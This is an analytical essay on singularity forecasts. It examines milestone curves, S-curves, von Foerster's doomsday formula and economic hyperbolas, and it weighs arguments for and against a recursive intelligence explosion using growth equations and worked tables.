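| 32 | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33 | 2021 | 2515 |

Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, compared these forecasts with events. The exponential fit implied five new milestones by the time of the paper, and he saw none on the scale of the internet, DNA or nuclear energy. He therefore stands by his forecast dates of 2033 and 2078, and thinks the complexity of human life is at its peak and will soon decline.

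The fit is exponential in the number of milestones, not in years. Each gap is less than half as long as the one before, so the gaps add up to a finite total, as the doubling times of a hyperbola do, and the fit reaches infinity in about 2022. Kurzweil makes a milder claim, that the rate of progress doubles every ten years, so that 20 years' worth of progress at the pace of 2000 would take 14 years, and the next 20 years' worth only seven. The historian Michael Bess complains in *Appendix L* that this reasoning "quickly veers into the absurd". He would be right if the intervals kept halving, because progress would then become infinite in 2028. But if the rate doubles every ten years, the intervals are about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and their total grows without limit. Kurzweil's claim therefore implies great advances every few years by now, but not infinite progress in the 2020s. A real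 absence of such advances since 1995 would count against him.

The five missing milestones are weaker evidence against a singularity in 2045. In 2012 Modis himself warned that the date implied by the exponential fit could easily be wrong by more than 20 years.

### Who decides what counts as a milestone

Modis was judging his own forecast when he found no new milestones. Many people would now count AI as one. If it were dated to 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, the last three gaps between milestones would be 50, 45 and 27 years, which is acceleration, though far less than the exponential fit requires. Modis instead suggests that AI might be part of a cluster of developments in 2033, along with robotics, nanotechnology and a human mission to Mars. He also mentions Boyer's guess that the next milestone will be the devastation of other species and the environment. A forecast that gives a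 year but no specific event is hard to disprove, because something important will probably happen in the early 2030s.

The biologist PZ Myers objected that Kurzweil had chosen many of the early evolutionary events on his charts arbitrarily, and critics argue that people list recent events in much finer detail than remote ones. Kurzweil replies that lists from many separate sources show the same pattern. But the compilers all lived at about the same time, so they could share a bias towards recent events. The sources were not fully independent either. Modis admits that he supplied the dates for one list himself, that another consisted of his own guesses, and that some data came from an assignment a biology professor posted online for a class.

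Forgetting alone could produce the curve. Suppose that important events happen at a steady rate, but that an event ten times as old is a tenth as likely to be listed. The list will then have about as many events from 10 to 100 years ago as from 100 to 1,000 years ago, and so on. Each event will be, on average, a fixed fraction of the age of the one before, so anyone who makes such a list, in any century, will find a singularity close to their own time. Modis's milestones fit this pattern. From the Big Bang to the cluster of 1950, their age falls by an average factor of 2.1 per milestone, which is also the factor in his exponential fit.

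Modis raised this possibility in an afterthought to his 2012 chapter. Someone had told him that Facebook deserved a place beside the internet, and he wondered whether people a thousand years from now would remember either. He has a better answer to the complaint that the Big Bang and the internet don't belong on one chart. He found that leaving out all the milestones before human beings would make little difference to the fit. But leaving them out wouldn't remove the bias towards recent events, which affects human history too.

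Other ways of counting can show a slowdown. *The 'crisis of noosphere' as a limiting factor* (Lahoz-Beltra, 2014) cites Jonathan Huebner's claim that innovation is declining and that patents have been falling since the late nineteenth century. The total number of patents has risen greatly since then, so the claim makes sense only for patents per person. Dividing by population is reasonable for measuring how inventive people are, but a singularity depends on the total amount of invention.

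In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis calls Kurzweil's work "para-science" because it lacks precise definitions, careful checks of the data and estimates of uncertainty. These are fair standards, but Modis's own milestones meet them only partly. He reports that the BBC programme *Horizon*, which was planning a film on the subject, found even his own publications "too speculative".

### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

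Modis also argues, more generally, that natural growth always follows an S-curve. A rumour, for example, spreads more slowly once few people are left who haven't heard it. He is surely right that nothing physical can grow exponentially for ever, but a forecaster also needs to know at what level growth will stop.

The table shows a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year, first without a ceiling and then with two different ones.

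| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 31,728 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 999 | 511,857 |

After five years, a ceiling of 1,000 lowers the total by only about 3 per cent. After ten years, the effect of that ceiling is obvious, but a ceiling of a million still has no noticeable effect. When an S-curve has reached a share p of its ceiling, the matching exponential is higher by a fraction p/(1 − p). At 13 per cent of the ceiling, the difference is 15 per cent, which Modis considers large enough for most people to notice. The ceiling is then only about eight times the current level, or about three doublings away.

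Modis tries to locate the ceiling earlier. He argues that a process can't seriously affect society until it has reached roughly a tenth of its final size, just as a tree seedling is vulnerable to rabbits until it has grown. In his examples, which include American oil production and world population, the share at that stage was between 7 and 13 per cent. By this rule, any trend that already matters should grow at most fourteenfold from there. Three examples and an analogy are little support for such a general rule, and one of the examples has since proved wrong. In 2012 he expected the number of transistors on a chip to rise by less than a factor of eight. Intel's Poulson chip of that year had about 3 billion, and Nvidia's H100, released ten years later, has 80 billion. The H100 is a larger chip of a different kind, but the increase is still much bigger than the rule allows.

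His two fits to world population use the same method but give ceilings that differ by a factor of more than 100, depending on the period and spacing of the data. The fit to data from 1900 to 2009 is an S-curve that flattens below 10 billion in this century. The fit to data from the year 0 to 2000, spaced too widely to show the recent slowdown, gives a ceiling of 1.75 trillion in about the year 2700.

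Even so, Modis makes a sound criticism of how Kurzweil judged his own fits. Kurzweil relied on the correlation between the data and the curve, which can be perfect even when the two are far apart, as with a steep line and a nearly flat one. Modis fitted an S-curve and an exponential to American economic output and compared them with chi-square, a measure of how far the data lie from the curve. The S-curve fitted more closely, with a score of 1,112 against 3,250 for the exponential.

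### Kurzweil's reply and Modis's record

Kurzweil agrees that exponential growth eventually levels off. According to Modis, he replies that this will happen only after the singularity, so the two men disagree only about timing. The reply is reasonable, because an S-curve counts against the singularity only if its ceiling is low enough to prevent it. Modis's own numbers support Kurzweil here. Kurzweil puts the ultimate limit of computing at 10⁵⁰ calculations per second or more. Modis thinks growth will stop at least 25 orders of magnitude below that, mostly because people will stop wanting more, just as they stopped wanting thinner pocket calculators. But this still allows up to 10²⁵ calculations per second, a billion times Kurzweil's estimate for a human brain.

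Kurzweil also says that when one technology levels off, a new one takes over. In *There will be no singularity*, Modis (2011) answers that periods of slow growth separate successive S-curves. He adds in his 2012 chapter that the small curves together form a larger S-curve, which also levels off. In this model, product generations get longer until the midpoint of the large curve and shorter after it. Rapid product changes, which look like acceleration, are therefore a sign that a technology is nearing exhaustion. For example, someone who sees computer models change three times as often as before could conclude that the technology is 87 per cent exhausted.

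Modis applied this method to Microsoft Windows. Windows XP had lasted longest, and its two successors had lasted about half as long. He concluded that Windows as a technology would be about 70 to 80 per cent exhausted by 2012. But Windows 10 lasted more than six years, longer than XP, so XP did not mark the midpoint.

Modis's other forecasts have a mixed record. In the late 1980s, when many people expected AIDS to spread without limit, he fitted an S-curve to American data up to 1988. The curve implied that AIDS would level off at 2.3 per cent of all deaths in the mid-1990s, and later figures agreed. His ceiling of 72 per cent for American internet use proved far too low, yet he still wrote in 2012 that use had reached its ceiling. The Pew researcher Hitlin (2018), in *So many Americans are now online that social media use has plateaued*, found that internet use had been stable for about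 two years, so it did level off, but more than a decade later than Modis had announced.

Kurzweil and Modis can each readily explain a failed prediction. Kurzweil can say that the next technology is on its way if growth stops, and Modis can say that a new S-curve has begun if growth resumes.

### Three S-curves for AI

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, applied S-curves to AI. They took a count of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023 and fitted the running total with the sum of three logistic curves, one for each wave of AI research:

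total = a₀ + the sum over the waves of a/(1 + e^(−(t − m)/w))

Here a₀ is a starting value, a is the number of systems a wave eventually adds, m is the year in which it grows fastest, and w sets how long it lasts. For the current deep-learning wave, they found a = 1,665, m = 2024.5 and w = 4.3. They conclude that AI is now developing at its fastest, that this wave will fade around 2035 to 2040 without a theoretical breakthrough, and that a singularity is therefore unlikely in the foreseeable future.

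That conclusion does not follow, because they counted systems without measuring what the systems could do. A machine that could take over AI research would add only one to the total. Even if the wave fades as predicted, developers would produce about as many well-known systems between 2023 and 2040 as they did in the previous 70 years. The data also stop in 2023, before the supposed peak, so the predicted decline comes entirely from the formula. Modis's milestone curve has the same weakness, since its midpoint coincides with his last milestone.

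The comparison with other formulas also only partly favours S-curves. The three-wave model fitted the data much better than a plain exponential. But Jin and colleagues also tried a log-periodic power law, a formula that researchers use for financial bubbles, in which growth speeds up towards a critical date. On a standard score that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better, the three-wave model got 168.6 and the power law got 168.9, a difference too small to favour either. The record of AI systems is thus compatible both with a wave that is about to slow down and with growth that accelerates towards a fixed date.

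Counts of AI papers on a preprint server gave a similar peak, at the end of 2024. For papers on language processing, the fit puts the peak in 2022 and implies that only about 14,000 more will ever be published after 2023, which is implausibly few given that ChatGPT had just made the field famous.

### Von Foerster's doomsday

The best-known hyperbola in this debate describes the number of people in the world. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, an article in the journal *Science*, started from the usual equation for a population N:

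dN/dt = aN

Here a is the birth rate minus the death rate. Biologists often assume that a falls as a population becomes crowded, which leads to an S-curve. Von Foerster and his colleagues, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, suggested that human beings are different because they communicate. A larger population can cooperate better against nature, so a might rise with N:

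dN/dt = a₀ × N^(1 + 1/k)

The solution is a hyperbola, N = K/(t₀ − t)^k, which becomes infinite in the year t₀. They fitted it to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s and obtained:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

The estimates typically differed from the curve by only 7 per cent. The year 2026.87 corresponds to 13 November 2026, von Foerster's birthday. The margin of error was five and a half years, so the exact day was a joke, and the University of Illinois Alumni Association's *Ingenious* (2020) calls the formula "tongue-in-cheek". Science News used a less cautious headline, *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960), but the article itself said that population would approach infinity if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. It said people should limit their families to just over two children, because otherwise their descendants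 would "be squeezed to death" rather than starve.

The table compares the formula with approximate actual figures.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Formula's yearly growth | Actual yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 | 14% | 1% |

The mathematician Brad Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, halfway between the formula's publication and its doomsday date, the population was still higher than the formula predicted. But the growth rate had been falling since about the end of the 1960s and was already only half what the formula required, so anyone who checked only the total would have wrongly thought the formula was working. For the start of 2026, the formula gives about 205 billion people, roughly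 25 times the real number.

The curve stopped fitting the data because people began to have fewer children. In von Foerster's model, a more capable society always turns its advantages into a larger population, but Modis argues that rising living standards gave people things they would rather do than raise large families. He notes that only China, with a fifth of the world's people, imposed nationwide birth control by law. Growth slowed without the crowding or famine that critics of exponential curves usually expect to end it.

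Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne, with the population figures of his day, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These results seemed to justify confidence in the prediction. They suggest that the same process had operated for a very long time, but they could not show that it was about to end. The margin of error of five and a half years could not show this either, because it measures how precisely past data determine the date if the formula is right.

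Running the formula backwards also gives a strange result, placing the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began. Von Foerster and his colleagues treated this as entertainment and explained that cooperation means little when there is hardly anyone to cooperate with. Sharov and Gordon (2013), in *Life Before Earth*, took a similar result seriously. They estimated that the most complex genomes have doubled in functional length every 376 million years, and extended the trend back to a single unit of DNA, which gave an origin of life 9.7 billion years ago. The Earth is only about 4.5 billion years old, so they concluded that life began elsewhere. Other biologists have suggested that the earliest evolution was unusually fast, in which case the trend doesn't extend that far back.

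### Henry Adams's square roots

Fisher and Severini found an even earlier forecast for about the same time. The historian Henry Adams based his 1904 law of acceleration on the repeated doubling of coal production. By 1909 he had extended it to thought, and expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or earlier.

Adams's method makes the date much less impressive. He supposed that the length of each phase of history, in years, is the square root of the length of the one before. If a mechanical phase lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, an electrical phase would last about 17 years and the next phase about four, so thought would reach its limit in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted until 2000 instead, the limit would come in about 2025. The rule also depends on the unit of time. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, whose square root is 60, so counting in months would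 shorten the electrical phase from about 17 years to five. Adams's later date fell during an AI boom by coincidence, and his earlier date passed without incident.

### Hyperbolic growth in economic history

The failure of von Foerster's formula does not rule out hyperbolic growth in the economy, since output can keep accelerating after births slow down. Economists explain such growth by a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, better ideas raise production, and, for most of history, higher production fed more people.

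The blogger Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019), argues that the pattern is real. He says that an economist in ancient Egypt with modern methods could have plotted economic growth and found that it would reach infinity around the early twenty-first century. A Roman, a medieval Burgundian and a Victorian would all have found the same. If so, forgetting can't explain the curve, because it would produce a curve that points to the observer's own time. The weakness is that no growth records exist for Egypt or Rome, so the imaginary economists would all be using modern reconstructions.

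David Roodman, a researcher at the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, built the most careful version of the model in 2020. He used estimates of world output over 12,000 years and an equation in which the growth rate can rise with output. He added random shocks so that the model gives a range of possible futures instead of a single curve. In his central estimate, output reaches infinity in 2047. Roodman took this as a sign that long-run growth is unstable and might explode or collapse, though he did not believe output would become infinite. The slower growth of recent decades was unlikely under his model, much as falling birth rates were under von Foerster's.

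Ben Garfinkel, then at Oxford University, argued in the same year that the evidence for a hyperbola is weak. Most figures for the time before about 1500 are little better than guesses, and a smooth curve through them may reflect the assumptions of the people who made the guesses. He also thought that a few separate changes could explain the data as well as one continuous acceleration. Robin Hanson, for example, describes economic history as a series of exponential eras, in which the economy doubled about every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years since industrialisation. Over a long enough timescale, these eras together look like a hyperbola, but they do not imply any particular date for a singularity. Hanson takes seriously the possibility of another era with even faster growth, but two past transitions are very little evidence about when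 a third might come.

Defenders of the hyperbola can accept that growth stopped following it after 1960 and still argue that it may return. Alexander thinks the singularity was "cancelled" because greater wealth stopped producing more people, and so too few new researchers to keep growth accelerating. If AI could do research, wealth could increase the amount of research without population growth, and the old feedback might resume. The SSC Podcast (2019) version of the essay has the label "very speculative" and credits most of the good ideas to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Whether the feedback would resume depends on how well machines can replace researchers and how much progress the extra research would produce, and historical population figures don't measure either.

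## The argument from machines that improve machines

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion starts from a machine that is better than people at designing machines, and doesn't depend on any historical curve. Good wrote that an explosion would then "unquestionably" follow, but he didn't specify how much better each machine would be than its predecessor or how long it would take to build. If the improvements shrink fast enough, or the building times grow fast enough, machines could keep improving for ever without an explosion. Later proponents tried to supply these quantities.

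### Solomonoff's timetable and Chalmers's premises

In 1985, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff worked out how long each round of improvement would take. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, calls his reasoning the most compelling argument for a singularity. Suppose that computing speed doubles every 18 months because researchers need 18 months of work to double it. If programs running on the hardware they design replaced the researchers, they would think twice as fast after the first doubling and finish the next 18 months of work in nine months, and each later doubling would again take half as long. The intervals of 18, 9, 4.5 and so on add up to 36 months, so computing speed would become infinite three years after the programs took over. Hutter's version starts with a doubling time of two years, which gives a total of four years. He notes that Moore's law would then imply its own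 breakdown, through a sudden acceleration instead of the slowdown most people expect.

Solomonoff's argument assumes that only thinking time limits progress. The seventh doubling takes about nine days, in which the programs would have to design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips. Hutter expects the laws of physics to prevent a literal singularity, but he thinks today's computers are so far from the physical limits that an enormous change could come first. Even if he is right, manufacturing would fall behind Solomonoff's schedule long before computers reached those limits.

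Chalmers concentrated on the size of the improvements. In his 2010 paper he argued that there will be human-level AI, that it will soon lead to "AI+", which is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and that AI+ will soon lead to "AI++", which exceeds that person by at least as much as that person exceeds a mouse. He added to each premise the condition that nothing prevents the step. Hutter lists the obstacles Chalmers considered, including limits to intelligence, diminishing returns, disasters and a decision by people not to go ahead. Both think a lack of willingness is the most likely of these to prevent a singularity, though Hutter doesn't think it very likely.

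The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent machines. If the first AI+ is 10 per cent more intelligent than its human designers, it can design a successor at least 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and so on. At exactly 10 per cent each time, intelligence grows tenfold in 25 generations and a thousandfold in 73. This is an explosion if a generation takes a week, but if it takes five years, a thousandfold gain takes more than three and a half centuries.

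### Faster and more intelligent

Hutter shows that it matters that Solomonoff's series is about speed while Chalmers's thesis is about intelligence. He imagines a virtual world whose inhabitants are software copies of people. If engineers speed up the whole world evenly, the inhabitants notice only that everything outside seems to slow down. People outside see the inhabitants speed up until nobody can follow them, but no inhabitant has become any cleverer. If the engineers speed up the inhabitants but not their surroundings, each inhabitant can think longer about every decision but receives less new information per hour of thought. Hutter expects the extra thinking time to improve their decisions, though perhaps only up to a limit, because there may be a limit to what anyone can work out from a fixed amount of information.

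Walsh makes a similar point when he argues, adapting an idea from Vinge, that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. He says human intelligence also depends on years of experience and training. His argument works well against the view that fast chips alone will produce intelligence, but less well against Good, whose machine starts out better than any human researcher. Even a program that was only as good as a human researcher but ran a hundred times faster would do a century of thinking in a year, and might well use it to find better algorithms. How much it achieved would depend on how much of research is thinking, since thinking faster doesn't shorten experiments.

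Intelligence might also have a ceiling. Hutter and Legg's scale of intelligence runs from zero to one, and an ideal agent called AIXI, which no computer can run, has the highest possible score. At face value, this limit rules out an intelligence explosion. Hutter compares the problem to games. Anyone can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly. Perfect play also exists in chess, but finding it takes far too much computation, so programs can keep improving without reaching it.

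A change of scale can make the same progress look explosive. As a chess program's score I rises towards 1, the quantity 1/(1 − I) grows without bound, from 2 at a score of 0.5 to 100 at 0.99. Hutter considers the original scale more plausible, since a program that scores 0.99 isn't fifty times better at chess in any useful sense than one that scores 0.5. But he points out that a tiny advantage can decide who wins a contest. The practical question is how far people are below the upper limit. Hutter doubts that they are close to it, but says he can't rule it out.

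Walsh also objects to treating the human level as a tipping point. He writes that Copernicus and Darwin taught people that they are less special than they would like to believe. He also asks whether the level that matters is that of the average person or that of the cleverest one who ever lived. Proponents answer that people do the research that improves AI, so the relevant level is the one at which machines do that research better than the people who do it now, whether or not people are special in any other way. Walsh's further objection, that the argument depends on people being clever enough to build such a machine in the first place, is harder to answer. Yet he himself expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years of 2016, and doubted only that runaway self-improvement would follow.

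### Whether a more capable machine is a better designer

Walsh thinks one of the strongest arguments against a singularity is that being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's ability to do it. Neural networks had become much better at recognising speech and images by 2016, but this had not helped them improve the learning algorithm, which people had improved with difficulty. Walsh adds that people find it much easier to learn a particular task than to become better learners in general, and that intelligence test scores rose only slowly over a century.

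This described the systems of 2016 well, since a network that recognised speech could do nothing else. Current language models can write and test code, including the code for training other models. The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself but doubts that this will lead to an explosion. The comparison with people is also imperfect, because engineers can edit and copy a program but nobody can do that with a brain. Still, Walsh is right that the connection between ability and self-improvement needs evidence. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, identifies the key issue as "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra intelligence a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself.

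Chalmers's evidence about these returns was thin. He compared Alan Turing with an average person and argued that a relatively small difference in their ability to design things meant that Turing designed a computer while the average person designed "nothing of importance". In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad objects that this example comes from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns stay high after many rounds of improvement. He also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design computers, since many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have done his work. And Turing's machines had no obvious ability to design anything, so the example doesn't include even one round of a machine designing a better machine.

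These criticisms defeat the example. Chalmers could drop "always" and claim only that returns stay high until machines are far more intelligent than people, which is all that an explosion requires. But this weaker claim also needs evidence, which the example of one brilliant mathematician can't provide.

### Limits and bottlenecks

Walsh illustrates diminishing returns with a system whose first round of self-improvement raises its intelligence by half, and whose later rounds each add half as much as the one before. The additions are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so the system never reaches twice its original intelligence. The example proves that Good's "unquestionably" was too strong. But the limit depends heavily on how quickly real improvements shrink, which the example doesn't show. If each round added 90 per cent as much as the previous one, the limit would be six times the original level.

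Walsh also mentions Allen's complexity brake and limits from the theory of computation. Some problems with n items need about 2ⁿ steps. A computer a million times faster can handle only 20 more items in the same time, because 2²⁰ is about a million. Other problems are impossible for any computer to solve. Walsh is right about these computational limits, but they also apply to human researchers, and an explosion requires machines that far surpass people, not machines that can solve everything. He grants that much of AI works by finding good approximate answers to problems too hard to solve exactly, but notes that the quality of such answers also has limits.

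Thorstad makes a more specific objection about physical limits. The best circuits use transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom, the chips are hard to cool, and a new factory costs billions. He concludes that any route to better AI will eventually meet similar obstacles. As with McDermott's similar objection, a limit far above the human level would not prevent an explosion. AI can also improve through better algorithms, without smaller transistors. Thorstad replies that these gains may be limited if algorithms are already close to the best possible, but he gives no measurement to show that they are.

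Bottlenecks are a more immediate problem. Thorstad takes an example from a paper by the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, in which nine-tenths of a process can run faster and the remaining tenth can't. The whole process can then become at most ten times faster. If the nine-tenths runs a hundred times faster, the whole process runs 1/(0.1 + 0.9/100), or about 9.2, times faster. AI research includes steps that are hard to hurry, such as building data centres and waiting for training runs. The usual reply is that people will automate the slow steps as well, or reorganise the process to avoid them. Each success raises the limit, which would be a hundred times if only a hundredth of the process stayed slow. But an explosion in Solomonoff's sense requires the slow part to shrink quickly towards nothing.

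Thorstad thinks this is an extraordinary claim, which needs extraordinary evidence. He cites one of Bostrom's models, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. A claim like that deserves a low probability until somebody supports it well. However, Thorstad also considers a thousandfold gain in twenty years, the result of doubling every two years, too slow for an explosion. Some technologies have improved by many orders of magnitude, and he himself reports that the number of transistors in the best circuits grew 33-million-fold in fifty years. A critic who requires such fast growth for a singularity can reject it and still allow for a future that most people would find almost as strange.

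### Research that gets harder

Thorstad's most important objection comes from economics. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the fish near the surface are caught first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. He argues that discoveries get harder to make no matter who does the research, so replacing people with machines doesn't remove the problem.

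The standard study is "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020) by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They measure research productivity as a growth rate divided by the research effort behind it, so when growth is constant, productivity falls by the same factor that effort rises. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* reports their result for Moore's law: maintaining a doubling every two years took 18 times more research in 2014 than in 1971, so research productivity halved about every ten years. Fisher and Severini cite a 13-year halving, which is the figure for the American economy as a whole. Bloom and his colleagues found similar declines across a range of industries and concluded that "everywhere we look" ideas are getting harder to find.

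This is much better evidence than Chalmers's story about Turing, but economists disagree about what it implies for AI. Growth stayed fairly steady in the past because countries kept adding researchers, but the supply of people is limited. If AI can do research, the supply of researchers might grow as fast as AI improves. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* says that diminishing returns slow growth while recursive self-improvement speeds it up, and that either effect could be stronger.

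Jones, one of the four economists, does not think their finding rules out faster growth. Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of his article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, compares the economy to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. Rapid progress in the tasks that machines do has limited effects while slow-improving people still do the others. He expects this to delay the effects of AI, not to prevent them. If AI eventually automated almost all the weak links, he writes, American income per person might grow by more than 5 per cent a year, compared with about 2 per cent over the past 150 years. Income would then double about every 14 years instead of every 35, which would be remarkable but is nothing like Solomonoff's three years. (Anthropic hired Jones in June 2026, after the article had reached the proof stage.)

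### The condition for acceleration

A short equation, which economists use in various forms, shows what the two sides disagree about:

dA/dt = c × R^λ × A^(1−β)

- A is the level of AI, measured by how much research it can do.
- R is the research effort that goes into improving it, and c is a constant.
- λ (lambda) is the return to extra effort. If λ = 1, twice the effort gives twice the progress. It is less than 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work or get in one another's way.
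- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β = 0, the growth rate from a given effort never falls. If β = 1, a given effort adds the same absolute amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage.

While people do the research, R grows slowly. If AI takes it over, R becomes proportional to A. Putting A in place of R, and absorbing the extra constant into c, gives:

dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β)

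Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage rate of growth, c × A^(λ−β). This rate rises as AI improves only if λ is greater than β. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, AI continues to improve, but its percentage rate of growth falls.

The equation also implies that each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With λ = 0.7 and β = 1, that ratio is 2^0.3, or about 1.23. With λ = 1 and β = 0.8, it is 2^(−0.2), or about 0.87, so infinitely many doublings take only 1/(1 − 0.87), or about 7.7, times as long as the first. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

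| Doublings | Gain in AI level | Years if λ = 0.7, β = 1 | Years if λ = β | Years if λ = 1, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 7.9 | 5 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 30 | 10 | 5.8 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 273 | 20 | 7.2 |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 2,211 | 30 | 7.6 |
| all | infinite | never | never | 7.7 |

A modest change in λ and β cuts the time needed for a billionfold gain from two thousand years to less than eight, so reasonable people can accept the same mechanism and expect very different results. The first few rows are much closer together, though. Even in the slowing case, AI becomes 32 times better in about eight years.

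The starting speed also matters. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, quotes an estimate by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that an automated researcher working day and night at ten times human speed would do roughly fifty times as much in a week as a person. Replacing every human researcher in this way would raise R fiftyfold and, with λ = 0.7, the growth rate about 15-fold. In the slowing case, the growth rate would then decline but stay above the old rate until AI had improved about 9,000-fold. Showing that λ is less than β therefore rules out a runaway, but not a very large burst of progress.

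### Chips and the step to intelligence

The findings of Bloom and his colleagues can be used to estimate λ/β in the same equation. When growth is steady, R^λ must rise by the same factor as A^β, so λ/β is the number of doublings in A divided by the number of doublings in R. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21.5 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose eighteenfold, or about 4.2 doublings. The ratio is therefore about 5, far above the 1 that acceleration requires.

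For the whole economy, the estimate of λ/β is very different, at about 0.4 if income per person is used to measure A. Research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth steady, and in 13 years at 2 per cent a year, income per person rises by only 29 per cent, or 0.37 of a doubling. Both estimates are rough, but they show that falling research productivity doesn't settle whether an explosion could happen. Falling productivity shows only that β is greater than zero, and an explosion requires β to be less than λ.

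If chip research effort must rise eighteenfold over 21.5 doublings, each doubling takes about 14 per cent more work than the last. In Solomonoff's timetable, this growing difficulty makes each interval 0.57 times the previous one instead of half, which delays his singularity by only six months, from 36 months to 42. The time needed to build factories is a far more serious objection to his argument.

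The same point affects Thorstad's criticism of Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom wrote that the rate of change in intelligence equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. *Optimisation power* is the quality-weighted effort put into improving the system, and *recalcitrance* is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. If optimisation power grows in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. For an explosion, Bostrom suggested that recalcitrance might instead be inversely proportional to intelligence, which makes dI/dt proportional to I² and growth hyperbolic. He supported this with Moore's law, assuming that roughly constant effort had kept capacity doubling every 18 months.

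Thorstad objects that the effort rose eighteenfold rather than staying constant, and concludes that the recalcitrance of hardware has been increasing. But that is the rise in the effort needed for a doubling, whereas Bostrom defined recalcitrance by the effort needed for one more unit. By 2014 a doubling added about three million times as many transistors as it had in 1971, so the effort per transistor fell by a factor of roughly 165,000. Bostrom was wrong that effort was constant, but his corrected model would still give hyperbolic growth if hardware were all that mattered.

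Thorstad's other, much stronger objection to Bostrom is that growth in hardware isn't the same as growth in intelligence. If intelligence grew in proportion to transistors, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, and he doubts that anyone could say what this means. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear improvements in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and the modelling of oil reserves.

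Walsh points out, however, that whether an improvement looks linear depends on the scale. In chess's Elo rating system, a 400-point lead corresponds to expected odds of ten to one. If a program gains 400 points every few years, its rating rises linearly while its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Neither scale is the true measure of intelligence, and the most useful measure for an intelligence explosion is how much AI research a system can do.

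Proponents also have an answer that avoids measuring intelligence. Doubling the hardware lets a company run twice as many copies of the same program. Research effort then doubles even though no copy is cleverer, and λ accounts for any waste when more copies work on the same problems. This answers Thorstad's complaint about transistors, but it depends on someone building and paying for the extra chips.

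### What the equation leaves out

The most important omission is computing power for experiments. AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and an extra million automated researchers would be of little use if they were all waiting for the same chips. Let K be the computing power available for experiments, and suppose that effective research effort is R = A^a × K^(1−a), where a is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much thinking contributes. If K is fixed, the condition for acceleration changes from λ > β to aλ > β.

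This can reverse the result. With λ = 1, β = 0.8 and a = 0.5, the exponent λ − β changes from 0.2 to 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. Each doubling then takes 1.23 times as long as the last, as in the slowing case. The slowdown is greater if thinking can't replace experiments at all, because research stops speeding up once every chip is busy. The effect is smaller if better ideas let researchers learn more from small experiments. Hutter considered an explosion with fixed computing power implausible, even if the algorithms kept improving.

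In the equation, every improvement also feeds back immediately, but developers have to train, test and deploy a new model before it can help design its successor. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the time this takes the generation time, and finds that growth can't reach infinity at a finite date unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. Growth can still be fast without that. Suppose each generation takes six months, and the first multiplies the level of AI by 2, the next by 4, the next by 8 and so on. After two and a half years, the level would be 32,768 times higher. Growth would be faster than any exponential, but the level would still be finite at every date.

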